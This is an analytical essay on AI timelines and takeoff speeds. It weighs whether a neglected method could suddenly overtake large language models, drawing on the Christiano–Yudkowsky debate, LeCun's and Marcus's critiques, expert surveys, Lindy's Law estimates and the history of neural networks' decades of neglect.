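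Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs which could have come many years earlier are "rather rare" where the possible profits are extreme. His examples of such breakthroughs include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat, none of which had attracted much research money. A stronger example is the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics that carries a million-dollar prize. Nobody knows whether billions of dollars would have solved it by now, and the proof, if someone finds one, may be short despite being hard to find.

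### Go, chess and the networks of 2012

AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go with few new ideas, which looks like a problem for Christiano's view. When he talked with Cotra and Yudkowsky six days after the first exchange, he said that Yudkowsky was still overestimating the jump. He also said that heavy investment in "Better Software" is no reason to expect slow progress at Go, because so little of it had gone into Go. Individual programmers had led work on the game until a large laboratory took it up with far more money, staff and computing power. On this reading, the jump came mostly from the change in who was competing.

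Yudkowsky accepts much of the description, and he too stresses that no other team of that size was attempting anything similar. He disagrees with Christiano about whether the decisive step in AI will also come in an area where few people are working. Christiano thinks the enormous value of the prize rules that out in most cases.

He asked Yudkowsky to predict whether neural networks had made a noticeable jump in the strength of chess programs. Programmers had worked on chess for decades, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* lists the gradual improvement of chess engines among Christiano's preferred comparisons. The contrast with Go is suggestive, but investment is not the only difference between the games. Programmers had long had workable rules for judging a chess position, such as counting pieces, but had never managed to write them for Go. Learned judgement therefore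 helped more in Go, regardless of investment.

Even on Christiano's reading, whoever gains from an uncrowded problem need not be an outsider. In Go, the first rich organisation to look for the remaining advances found them.

The same reading fits neural networks before 2012. The Toronto team won ImageNet by such a wide margin because few others were training large networks on photographs. Better-funded teams arrived once the result was public. A large gain had gone unnoticed while the area was inexpensive and had few researchers, and it became widely known soon after more teams joined.

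It is also doubtful that the gain had been achievable ever since the perceptron. If the computers of the 1980s were as inadequate as Norvig's experience suggests, it may have been achievable for only a few years before someone achieved it. That makes the precedent weaker evidence that a large gain can go undiscovered for decades, even in a small field.

The sums are now much larger. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Some of this would have been spent without AI. Much of it pays for data centres, which are used to run the current approach to AI at enormous scale, and only a small part pays anyone to look for a different approach.

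### How search uses up large gains

A small calculation shows why more effort should leave smaller surprises. Suppose that a possible improvement is waiting somewhere in a field, and that each person-year of work has the same chance *p* of finding it. After *N* person-years, the chance that nobody has found it is

(1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose also that the chance of finding an improvement is proportional to its size. One person-year of work has a 1 in 100 chance of finding an improvement of 1,000%, a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one of 100%, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one of 10%. The chances that each has not yet been found are then as follows.

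| Person-years of search | 1,000% gain | 100% gain | 10% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 3,000 | almost 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 30,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5% |

Each tenfold increase in the effort spent on a field cuts the gain that could plausibly remain by a factor of ten. An outsider might well find a way to double performance in a field with 300 person-years of work behind it. By this rule, the largest gain likely to remain after 30,000 person-years is around 1%, far too little for a small team to overtake a large one.

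The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on assumptions that may fail in AI. The calculation treats person-years as independent, but researchers who read the same papers and apply for the same jobs tend to try the same things. It assumes that people recognise an improvement when they find it, but a promising method may perform badly at first and be dropped. It also assumes a fixed stock of possible improvements, but cheaper computing adds to that stock. A commenter on Byrnes's post makes this last point. Training runs with as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime became cheap only recently, so decades of earlier work are weak evidence about methods that need that much.

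The most important assumption is that all the effort is aimed at the place where the gain lies. If a field has received 30,000 person-years of work, but only 1% of that was spent on or near a particular neglected method, then the method has received 300. The first row of the table then applies, and it is still more likely than not that a doubling remains to be found.

### Where the crowded field ends

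One commenter on the 2021 discussions used aircraft to make this objection. When the Wright brothers started, few people were working on heavier-than-air machines, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. Someone who treated all of flight as the field would have predicted steady progress, while someone who considered only aeroplanes would have allowed for a jump.

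The commenter imagines a small group that builds transformative AI with some "Technology X". A defender of Christiano could then say that the theory still held, because AI had been crowded but Technology X had not. If defenders can redefine the crowded field after the event, the theory does not predict much. The same problem arises with startups, which sometimes beat large companies at something the large companies would have liked to do.

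Part of the answer is that startups' successes have to be weighed against their failures. Another commenter suggested comparing average returns. If startup investors earned 100% while the rest of the economy earned 5%, large companies would clearly be missing something. If startup investors earned 10%, the few famous successes would be an ordinary reward for risk.

Christiano argues that the story of Technology X could equally apply to solar panels, fusion reactors, rockets or semiconductors. If it were a good guide, a large share of progress in those fields would come from little-known methods that suddenly overtook the leading ones. He says this happens sometimes but accounts for a minority of progress. This answers the objection that his theory can't be tested, because one can define a field broadly, around a goal that many people care about, and measure how much of its progress came from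 such methods. But the result doesn't show whether a given case will fall in the minority.

His bet that people will adopt a better method early depends on the size of the field. A new method usually starts out worse than the old one and improves faster. In a small field, nobody pays attention to it until it takes the lead, but in a large one, people notice early and invest a significant fraction of what the old method receives well before the new one catches up. He gives solar power, digital computers, early automobiles and deep learning as examples. In 2021, when companies were already investing heavily in deep learning, he called it "currently useless for virtually all tasks".

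If a new method starts at 1/64 of the old one's performance and gains on it fourfold each year, it catches up after three years, and anyone who plots both can see in advance that it will. Another commenter with a similar view expected at least about three years of notice before transformative AI.

Christiano thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within twenty years, though unlikely within five. But he doubts that a change of method would go unnoticed while one small group exploited it, because a team that showed something promising would soon attract imitators and offers of money, and would not stay small.

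The first commenter agreed that this was plausible but replied that it doesn't make the change predictable far in advance. New ideas may change the rate of progress without causing a sudden jump, and nobody can extrapolate past a change that hasn't happened yet. The commenter also argued that the number of people working on LLMs may reflect the kind of progress available today, and is much weaker evidence about whether a different kind is possible. Fields that offer many small, profitable improvements attract many people because ordinary skill is enough to make progress in them, while fields that need one large idea attract few.

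Heavy investment in one approach can even draw researchers away from neighbouring ones. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning, has argued that LLMs "sucked the oxygen out of the room" and that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly by ending the open publication of leading research. If he is right, fewer people are working on some alternatives than would have been without the boom, and those alternatives have been explored less thoroughly than total AI spending suggests.

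Greenblatt's long reply to Byrnes avoids the question of boundaries. Byrnes had put the objection to his own view as "someone would have already found it". Greenblatt thinks a related argument is much stronger, which is that someone will have an incomplete version of the new method before anyone has a complete one. This argument assumes nothing about how many people have been looking. It applies as much to a method that five people know about as to one that thousands work on, provided the incomplete version does something that others can see and value. Byrnes denies that it would, since he expects early versions to do nothing that LLMs can't already do better.

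Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for work within the current approach. Thousands of people are trying to train LLMs more cheaply, and a small group using the same kinds of chips and the same published results is unlikely to find something they have all missed. The argument is also strong for a new method that becomes useful gradually, because the incumbents would see it in time to copy it or buy the company. The spending on LLMs is little evidence about a method that stays useless until late, so there the case depends on whether such methods exist.

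Christiano concedes that newcomers can still seem to come from nowhere when a private project keeps quiet, for example by putting in 20 person-years of work before it announces anything, though he thinks this is becoming rarer. Byrnes estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years, which is about the same amount of work. If Byrnes is right about the amount, one unannounced project could do all of it.

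## The case that language models are the wrong approach, and what it says about timing

Critics of LLMs use the history of neural networks to argue that AGI is further off than the laboratories claim. They say the field is again crowding into one method while neglecting the right one, and will have to turn back. LeCun accepted the comparison when an interviewer raised it in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*. Industry had hesitated over convolutional networks, the image-recognition design he introduced in the late 1980s. Asked whether researchers were now ignoring other areas in favour of established designs, he said he thought that was the case with LLMs, though he saw nothing wrong with working on them to build products.

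The conclusion that human-level AI is far off depends on two claims, that LLMs will not reach human level and that a replacement will take a long time. The history shows that a field can back the wrong method, but not that AI researchers are doing so now. It is even weaker evidence for the second claim. Convolutional networks existed for more than twenty years before they succeeded at ImageNet, but a method that people ignore today could be at the start of such a period or near its end. Byrnes also thinks LLMs will fall short, but he expects the replacement to arrive with almost no warning.

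### LeCun's world models

LeCun left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in November 2025 and now chairs the startup AMI Labs. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports a talk on 1 April 2026 in which he said that LLMs fool people into thinking they are smart because they handle language well, but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

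His alternative is a *world model*, a system that takes the present state of the world and an action it imagines taking, and predicts the state that would follow:

predicted next state = f(present state, imagined action)

A machine with a good *f* can plan. It tries out sequences of actions in the model, feeding each predicted state back in as the next starting point, and then carries out the sequence that ends closest to its goal. LeCun complains that almost none of today's AI agents can predict what their actions will do, and he considers acting without such predictions bad and possibly dangerous. He would train world models on images, video, audio and scientific measurements, which are noisier than text and which he thinks LLM developers tend to ignore.

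A defender of LLMs could reply that a network trained to predict text may have to learn something like *f*, since much text describes actions and their results. LeCun doubts that text contains enough information for that. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that at the RAISE Summit in July 2026 he granted that LLMs can write code and pass the bar exam but called them essentially useless on signals such as industrial video. He thinks this is why there are still no household robots and no cars that drive themselves everywhere.

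LeCun blames the neglect of other methods on a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley, which he says leaves little room for approaches that may be more promising in the long term. He adds that more creative Chinese companies could get there first. He made these remarks in a *New York Times* article by Cade Metz, dated 26 January 2026, in which he also predicts that the industry will hit a dead end after years of work and hundreds of billions of dollars. New Savanna (2026) quotes the article, which also appeared in DT Next as *An AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd' is marching*.

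World models are neglected mainly in funding, and only by comparison. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and his new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion. Four technology companies planned to invest about 700 times as much, $725 billion, in 2026. AMI Labs also gives LeCun a stake in the argument. Gamble, who says in *AI for the Real World* that today's models will "absolutely" not reach human-level intelligence, discloses there that AMI Labs is in the portfolio of the investment firm Zetta. The laboratories building language models have a larger stake on the other side. An AFP report in Fortune (2025) contrasts LeCun's doubts with a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AGI "could come as early as 2026", and notes that such predictions help to justify the spending on hardware.

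LeCun's timeline is less extreme than his language suggests. He said at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, but would not have reached it. He expects reaching it to be harder than people think because that has been true throughout the seventy years of AI.

### Marcus's hybrids

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was criticising deep learning long before LeCun turned against LLMs. He resents the suggestion that LeCun came first, and complains in *The false glorification of Yann LeCun* that LeCun ignores the long history of the arguments he now makes.

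Marcus's best-known statement of the case is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022. It collects errors that networks make on cases unlike their training data. One network mistook an apple for an iPod because someone had stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it, and another mistook an overturned bus on a snowy road for a snowplough. Marcus argues that more data of the same sort won't fix this, since new cases keep arising that nobody collected. In a 2025 commentary for Fortune, he recalls that the field was "absolutely furious" with him. He traces the enthusiasm for scaling to a 2020 OpenAI paper claiming that simple equations linked a model's performance to its size, data and compute. He thinks the same belief lay behind Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025.

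Marcus would combine neural networks with symbolic AI, an approach researchers call neurosymbolic. The network would handle tasks it does well, such as recognising objects, while explicit rules and logic would handle the reasoning. In an older talk, O'Reilly's *AI needs a training reboot*, he listed common sense, planning, analogy and reasoning as the parts of intelligence that needed other methods.

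Marcus's case reverses the roles of the 1960s, when symbolic AI was the main approach and neural networks lost their funding. But symbolic methods have already had decades as the main approach, with much of the field's money and respect, and they did not produce AGI. Marcus needs a combination of symbolic methods and neural networks to succeed where neither did alone. That is possible, and the history of neural networks gives some support to the idea that an old method can revive when something else changes. Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning* in 2018 that training many-layered networks was not a new idea in 2012, but that more data and computing power had made it practical for the first time.

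### What the AAAI survey measured

Critics often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society for AI researchers. It accompanied a report by 24 experienced researchers on the future of their field. Of those who answered the survey's question on AGI, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

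Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents this as the verdict of 475 AI researchers on scaling up LLMs. But the question covered current AI approaches in general, of which LLMs are only the most prominent, and 475 is the number who took part in the whole survey. According to AAAI (2025), about 20% of participants were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in companies. They could choose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55% chose the questions on reasoning, while 31% chose those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If the share who answered the AGI question was somewhere between those two, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people.

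People tend to choose topics they work on, and 79% of those who answered the questions on reasoning said the topic was relevant to their own research. Of the same group, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what it takes to reach human-level reasoning. This strongly supports Marcus's view, but many of the respondents are specialists, and Bostrom's warning that researchers overrate their favourite technique applies to them too.

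The answers also reveal little about when respondents expect AGI. The question was about scaling up what exists, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 from LLMs plus one new idea could honestly tick "unlikely". A respondent who ticked "unlikely" might also still put the chance that scaling is enough at one in five. Parts of the survey report are more hopeful than the headline figure. Its chapter on AI with a body argues that text lacks the common sense people take for granted, and that passively watching video won't teach a machine to act. But the same chapter suggests that researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks for a human-level system, and it finds no obstacle in principle.

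When surveys include a question about dates, experts give later ones than the laboratories do, but their answers are unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews two surveys of AI researchers about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 a year later. According to the review, rewording the question also changes the answers substantially. In June 2026 the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel still put AGI at 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century.

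Citing both the survey and the history of neural networks creates a further difficulty. The survey is persuasive if one trusts most experts on which methods will fail, but most experts famously got that wrong about neural networks. LLMs have nearly all the money, but these respondents lack confidence in them, as experts did in neural networks during their bad years. The history can therefore be used to defend LLMs against the academics as easily as to defend world models against Silicon Valley.

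### How long until the next advance

In his May 2026 reply, Alexander accepts for the sake of argument the critics' first claim, that AGI needs a new method. He estimates a one-in-four chance that the method will arrive within three to five years. The estimate comes from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb he explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Under this rule, the best guess for a process nobody understands is that it will last about as long again as it already has.

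The exact form follows from one assumption. Let *T* be the whole gap between two advances, let *a* be the years since the last one, and assume that today is a random moment in the gap. The fraction that has passed, *a*/*T*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait will last more than *t* further years if *T* is greater than *a* + *t*, which is the same as *a*/*T* being less than *a*/(*a* + *t*). So

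chance of still waiting after *t* years = *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*)

This chance is one half when *t* = *a*, so the median wait is *a*. It is three quarters when *t* = *a*/3, so there is a 25% chance that the advance comes sooner. The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote, which gives a median wait of nine years and a 25% chance of an advance within three. Counting instead from 2010, his date for the start of modern deep learning, gives a median of sixteen years and a 25% chance within a little over five. The formula also gives the figure in his other post, a 22% chance that a seven-year-old trend will end within two years, since 1 − 7/9 ≈ 0.22.

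The result depends heavily on which advance is taken as the starting point. Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to today's LLMs, and the formula gives a different forecast for each.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 1950s | about 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |
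| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings, 2022 | 4 | 1 year | 4 years | 12 years |
| Models that reason in written steps, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |

So the forecast depends on how much has to change, and the two sides disagree about that. Alexander places LeCun's method inside deep learning but outside LLMs, so the rows for 2010 and 2017 fit it best. Marcus wants to add something from outside deep learning, so 2010 is probably the most recent date that fits his view. The first row suits someone like the computer scientist Jérémie Sublime, who argues in *The AI Race* (2025) that deep neural networks as such are a poor basis for AGI, and that the threat from AI therefore lies in the misuse and poor regulation of present systems.

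Alexander leaves out the right-hand column. A reader who accepts a 25% chance of a new method within three years must also accept a 25% chance that it takes more than 27 years. The rule supports his main conclusion, that needing a new method is no reason to dismiss the risk, but it supports the critics' long timelines just as well.

The rule would also have done badly just before the most important event on his list. In 2008, 41 years after the multi-layer perceptron, someone using it would have put the chance of a comparable advance within two years at 2/43, or about 5%. One miss doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but it does show that the rule takes no account of changes like the cheaper computing and larger sets of photographs that were about to make an old idea work. A more general worry is that the rule assumes people ask the question at a random moment between advances. They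 ask when the next method will come mainly while the present one is booming, so they may be asking early in the gap, in which case the rule makes the wait look too short. Alexander instead treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers is growing at an unprecedented pace. If LeCun is right about the herd, though, most of the newcomers are working on LLMs, so they may not shorten the wait for a different method.

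The rule also predicts when the next success will come, but Alexander's list mixes successes with inventions. The 1950s entry is an invention that took more than fifty years to succeed, the 2010 entry is that success, and the transformer went from invention to success in only five years. If nobody has yet invented the method that AGI needs, we have to wait for both its invention and its success. If somebody already has, as was true of neural networks in 1990, the date of the last advance helps very little in predicting when the method will start to work.

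Alexander and LeCun disagree less about the next five years than they seem to. The formula gives a 24% to 36% chance that an advance the size of deep learning or the transformer arrives by 2031. LeCun says that by then, if all goes very well, researchers might be convinced that they are on a good path. Both think a new method probably won't have proved itself by then. Once one has, LeCun expects reaching human level to take a long time, while Alexander expects the laboratories to get there quickly.

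### Whether the laboratories would switch

Alexander's second argument is that new methods tend to arrive when they are needed. In the past, he writes, they let scaling continue after more compute had stopped improving the old method. More compute still improves LLMs, so the laboratories have no reason to risk much on anything else. If LLMs stall, he expects the laboratories to find a replacement within months among the proposals they already have.

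Alexander's readers suggested continual learning as a candidate. Today's models stop learning when their developers release them, and *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, in The Decoder, reports that the AAAI panel counted this among their shortcomings. One reader in the comments at Astral Codex Ten suggested that the obstacle is commercial. A company that replaces its model every couple of months gains little from one that keeps learning, and each customer would need a separate copy and would have to start again after every upgrade. If bigger models stopped being better, learning on the job would become the obvious thing to sell. This fits Alexander's picture, since a profitable idea would be waiting until companies had a reason to use it. Another reader, citing Byrnes, replied that nobody can add this ability to a system that learned by imitation, and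 that developers would have to train for it from the start. If so, the existing proposal is only the start of a research programme.

The history of AI is also evidence against a switch within months, because neural networks did not help researchers much until computing became cheap enough. The laboratories' large stock of compute shortens the wait only for a method that works well with the chips and data they already have, and LeCun's world models would need different data.

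Laboratories that had raised money on the promise of AGI from LLMs might also lose much of it when LLMs stalled, just as they needed it to develop something else. The AAAI report attributes the field's several past "winters" to overpromising.

Alexander's post on trend lines describes a succession of technologies that came to an end. Airspeed records rose as turbojets replaced propellers and other engines followed, each reaching its limit before a better one took over. Ramjets then topped out at about 3,500 km/h, and the record stands because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next step. AI companies do have a reason to pay, but demand can't guarantee that a usable next method exists. Alexander is relying on the laboratories having more methods in reserve than outsiders can see.

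### The results of 2026

This matters less if LLMs keep improving, and so far in 2026 they have. Live Science's report on the AAAI survey described recent releases as stagnating and quoted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and panel member, who called the gains from scaling since GPT-4 "incremental and expensive". Early in 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to data from the research organisation METR and forecast that progress would flatten. According to Alexander, the next model released was well above their curve.

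METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. By May 2026 METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. These results are stronger evidence against the 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall than against LeCun's view, since he already concedes that LLMs can write code.

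ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like worlds whose rules the player must discover by acting, comes closer to testing what LeCun says is missing. People can solve all of them. The best model scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with extra software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. It is hard to see how a system could do this without some ability to predict the effects of its moves. Still, these worlds are tiny and free of noise, while LeCun's claim is about handling camera and sensor data in real places such as kitchens. A household robot run by a descendant of today's LLMs would be much stronger evidence against him, and as of July he could still point out that nobody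 had built one.

Marcus's claim is harder to test, because LLM developers keep adding the kind of component he recommends. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step by strict logical rules. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Someone who believes in scaling will credit the network for finding the arguments, while Marcus could credit the symbolic checker for making them trustworthy. One of Alexander's readers, who thinks that LLMs are inherently limited, holds that current AIs "are no longer LLMs". If that is right, Marcus may turn out to be correct that a network alone is not enough, even though AGI arrives no later than the laboratories predicted.

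## How neglected neural networks were, and whether their success could be foreseen

The argument's first premise is that most AI experts dismissed neural networks for long stretches. Whether this is true depends on the period and on what counts as neglect. Neural networks lacked funding, publications and respect all at the same time only from about 1965 to the mid-1980s. During a second downturn, from the mid-1990s to about 2010, researchers published thousands of papers on neural networks, but the leading machine learning and computer vision conferences often rejected such papers.

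| Years | Money | Publications | Respect among AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s to about 1964 | Modest grants from the US Navy | Ahead of the symbolic school until the early 1960s | Mixed, with some rivals already hostile |
| About 1965 to 1985 | Little | Behind the symbolic school | Very low |
| 1986 to about 1994 | Rising fast from a low start | Behind, then catching up | Rising, but disputed |
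| About 1995 to 2010 | Little, apart from some companies and a Canadian programme | Ahead of the symbolic school, but often refused by leading conferences | Low |

### Money

The perceptron received less funding than its fame suggests. Rosenblatt's main funder was the US Navy's Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, who helped fund AI research there in the 1960s, put its budget for such work at $40,000 or $50,000. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), could spend hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions. Denicoff recalled that Rosenblatt never got money on that scale because he offered science rather than applications, and that his attempts to get more had failed well before *Perceptrons* came out in 1969.

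Richard O'Brien, who headed the biology division at Cornell, where Rosenblatt worked, remembered larger sums. He said that Rosenblatt received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until Congress, in the Pentagon's budget for 1970, told the military to fund only research of direct military use. Both men may be right, since the larger sums may have included money for Rosenblatt's other work, such as memory experiments on rats and detecting planets around other stars. Federal spending on science had already stopped growing quickly in about 1965. So part of the decline in funding for neural networks came from tighter budgets for all research without an obvious use, rather than from a judgment on neural networks themselves.

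Symbolic AI was far better funded. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) write in *Neurons Spike Back* that from 1964 to 1974 a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the money that ARPA and the Air Force gave to AI research. The figure comes from a 1982 study by James Fleck, and another historian takes it to be ARPA's share of all American funding for AI. On either reading, a few officials decided what most of the field worked on. But they cut symbolic projects too. In the early 1970s the military stopped paying for Stanford's robot Shakey, and DARPA abruptly ended a speech-recognition programme.

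In those years, even a good idea about neural networks could attract little support. As a doctoral student at Harvard, Paul Werbos worked out the method later known as backpropagation. By his account, a Harvard scientist told him in 1972 that using it to train many-layered networks would clearly work but was not important enough for a PhD. He applied it to political forecasting instead. He also says that Minsky showed no interest when he described the method to him.

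In 1981 Werbos asked Charles Smith, whom he was working for at MIT, to fund a project that would use backpropagation on neural networks. Smith replied that the idea was workable but that Werbos, a civil servant, was not the right person. Smith then moved to a Californian foundation that helped fund the group that made backpropagation famous in 1986. Werbos believes his idea reached that group by word of mouth, which David Rumelhart, one of its leaders, firmly denied. Either way, the foundation was soon paying other people to do similar work, so Smith may have turned Werbos down more because of his position than because of his idea.

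The field then gained money and people quickly. A conference on neural networks in Santa Barbara drew 60 people in 1985. One in San Diego drew 1,500 in 1987, and its successor in 1988 drew 2,200. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT estimated that the number of researchers in the field rose from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988.

Widrow, who had worked on neural networks in the 1960s, directed a DARPA study of them from October 1987 to February 1988. The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who had sponsored the study, said he believed the technology was more important than the atom bomb. The agency approved $33 million over 28 months, or about $14 million a year, compared with $49 million a year in the proposal and the roughly $50 million a year that DARPA had spent on AI in the previous decade. Other American agencies, the European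 Community and several European governments also started programmes, and by the end of 1990 some 300 firms were selling neural network products. It is hard to call this neglect, even though DARPA had given more money to the symbolic school.

Funding fell again in the 1990s. Cardon and colleagues write that support was very rare from 1995 to 2007, and that the small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio relied exclusively on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). The claim about CIFAR can be true only from 2004, when its programme under Hinton began. Neural networks also had paying users throughout. LeCun had developed a network at AT&T's Bell Labs that read handwritten postcodes, and banks adopted the technique to check the amounts on cheques.

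### Publications

Cardon and colleagues searched Web of Science, a database of scientific articles, for terms typical of each school, such as "expert system" and "logic programming" for the symbolic school and "perceptron" and "artificial neural network" for the neural one. For each period, they compared how many publications in each group other researchers had cited. By this measure, the symbolic school led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and the neural school has led since the mid-1990s, which is about when its supporters' worst years began.

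This odd result has two likely reasons. First, the symbolic school had collapsed. In the 1980s companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, and when these disappointed, the market for them fell apart. Second, the search terms leave out the most important rival by then, the support-vector machine, a method for sorting examples into classes that appeared in 1992 and worked very well on small sets of data. The neural school was therefore ahead of an approach that few people still backed, while the most respected work in machine learning went on elsewhere.

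Researchers who preferred support-vector machines commonly objected that training a neural network is not a convex problem. Training means searching for the weights that give the smallest error, much as a ball rolls downhill to the lowest point of a landscape. In a convex problem the landscape is a single bowl, so the ball always reaches the bottom. A neural network's landscape has many hollows, and nobody could guarantee that the ball would not stop in a poor one. LeCun called his colleagues' attachment to such guarantees "convexitis" and argued that if networks kept working without a guarantee, the theory needed to change.

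Cardon and colleagues' anonymous interviews include some of the best first-hand accounts of rejection. One computer vision researcher says that until 2010 anyone who admitted to working on a neural network "couldn't publish a paper". The researcher also recalls that CVPR, the main computer vision conference, refused LeCun's papers, and that nobody wanted to have lunch with him when he came as a guest professor. In 2007 NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected the group's papers, so they drove participants to a Vancouver hotel for their own meeting.

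People probably remember these events as more extreme than they were. The same researcher describes Krizhevsky as "like he was 17", though he was a graduate student when he won ImageNet. Journals and publishers also didn't reject all work on neural networks, and Bengio and LeCun managed to publish their case for many-layered ones in 2007.

The researcher also recalls how LeCun argued with his hosts. LeCun would say that his ten-layer network did as well as their methods, and they would ask what was new, since it did no better than his last one. He would answer that there was not enough data. At the time, the researcher says, only five laboratories in the world could get such networks to work. Reviewers who wanted better results on the data then available had reasonable grounds to reject these papers. The demand for convexity is harder to defend, because it let reviewers dismiss a method without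 considering how well it performed.

### Respect

Respect was the scarcest of the three in the 1970s. Many people took *Perceptrons* as proof that all neural networks were a dead end, though its theorems covered only networks with one layer of adjustable weights. David Block, who had worked with Rosenblatt, objected in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert had treated a provisional stage of the work as the finished design. He pointed to work on multilayer networks, which was difficult but promising. Hardly anyone outside the small group took this up.

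Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the accepted reading of *Perceptrons* to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own money and authority. Specialists could still disagree about what the book had shown. Olazaran adds that people rewrote the official history of the dispute after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

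Once neural networks were neglected, the neglect itself could be mistaken for evidence against them. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, listed the main grounds for their theory that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. One was "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how intelligence might work. But competing hypotheses were scarce partly because agencies had stopped funding work on them. How strongly expert neglect counts against a method therefore depends on how many of the experts examined it. If most were following a settled view, their combined opinions may be little stronger evidence than one expert's.

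By the 2000s, neural networks worked but lacked prestige. Liu quotes a conversation with Norvig in which the interviewer remembers Daphne Koller, a leading machine-learning researcher, saying in perhaps 2003 that the best handwriting recognisers were neural networks, but that they were too ad hoc to be worth pursuing. Norvig had similar doubts. He thought researchers had over-engineered their networks for one well-known collection of digits, to the point of debating what to change because of a single image. He now thinks the results should have been taken as a sign of a good approach, since they were better than anyone else's.

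This is the clearest case of the experts making an avoidable mistake, because they didn't need to forecast computing power to see that neural networks were already leading on a practical task. In 1990 or 2003, ranking methods by how well they read handwriting would have put neural networks near the top, much higher than their reputation did.

### Who expected them to succeed

Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on sudden advances in AI, was among those who dismissed neural networks. In November 2008 he published a post called "Logical or Connectionist AI?" ("connectionist" is an older word for work on neural networks). MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* reposted it and summarized its main point, that logic-based systems and neural networks are just two of many possible designs and not opposite sides of a great struggle.

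Yudkowsky thought that promoters had sold neural networks as a rebellion against logic, so that every failure of symbolic AI seemed to count in their favour. He replied that "ten thousand failures don't tell you what will work". He also noted that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, though he didn't think this alone justified any conclusion. In a 2007 post, "The Outside the Box Box", he had treated them as the standard example of an idea that people outside AI think is original. He saw them as a cliché, almost the opposite of a neglected idea. When a commenter signing as Marvin Minsky defended *Perceptrons* under the 2008 post, Yudkowsky answered that he was "no fan of neurons".

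Readers disagree about how badly this has aged. Some say he was plainly wrong about the most important method of the century so far. Others reply that almost everyone shared his opinion, and that the networks that later succeeded were different from those of 2007 and needed faster computers and many new ideas. In 2008 even the most enthusiastic laboratories had achieved little more than winning prizes for recognising handwritten digits.

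He also had his own reason to dislike the method. In a paper from the same period, he wrote that neural networks had "grown in power with the slow tweaking of decades" but remained opaque, so that nobody could tell how a network reached its decisions. He feared that AI researchers would end up with powerful techniques that nobody could make safe. That warning has held up much better than his view of the method's prospects. By 2023 he guessed that AI smarter than humanity might be no more than two breakthroughs away, each as important as the transformer.

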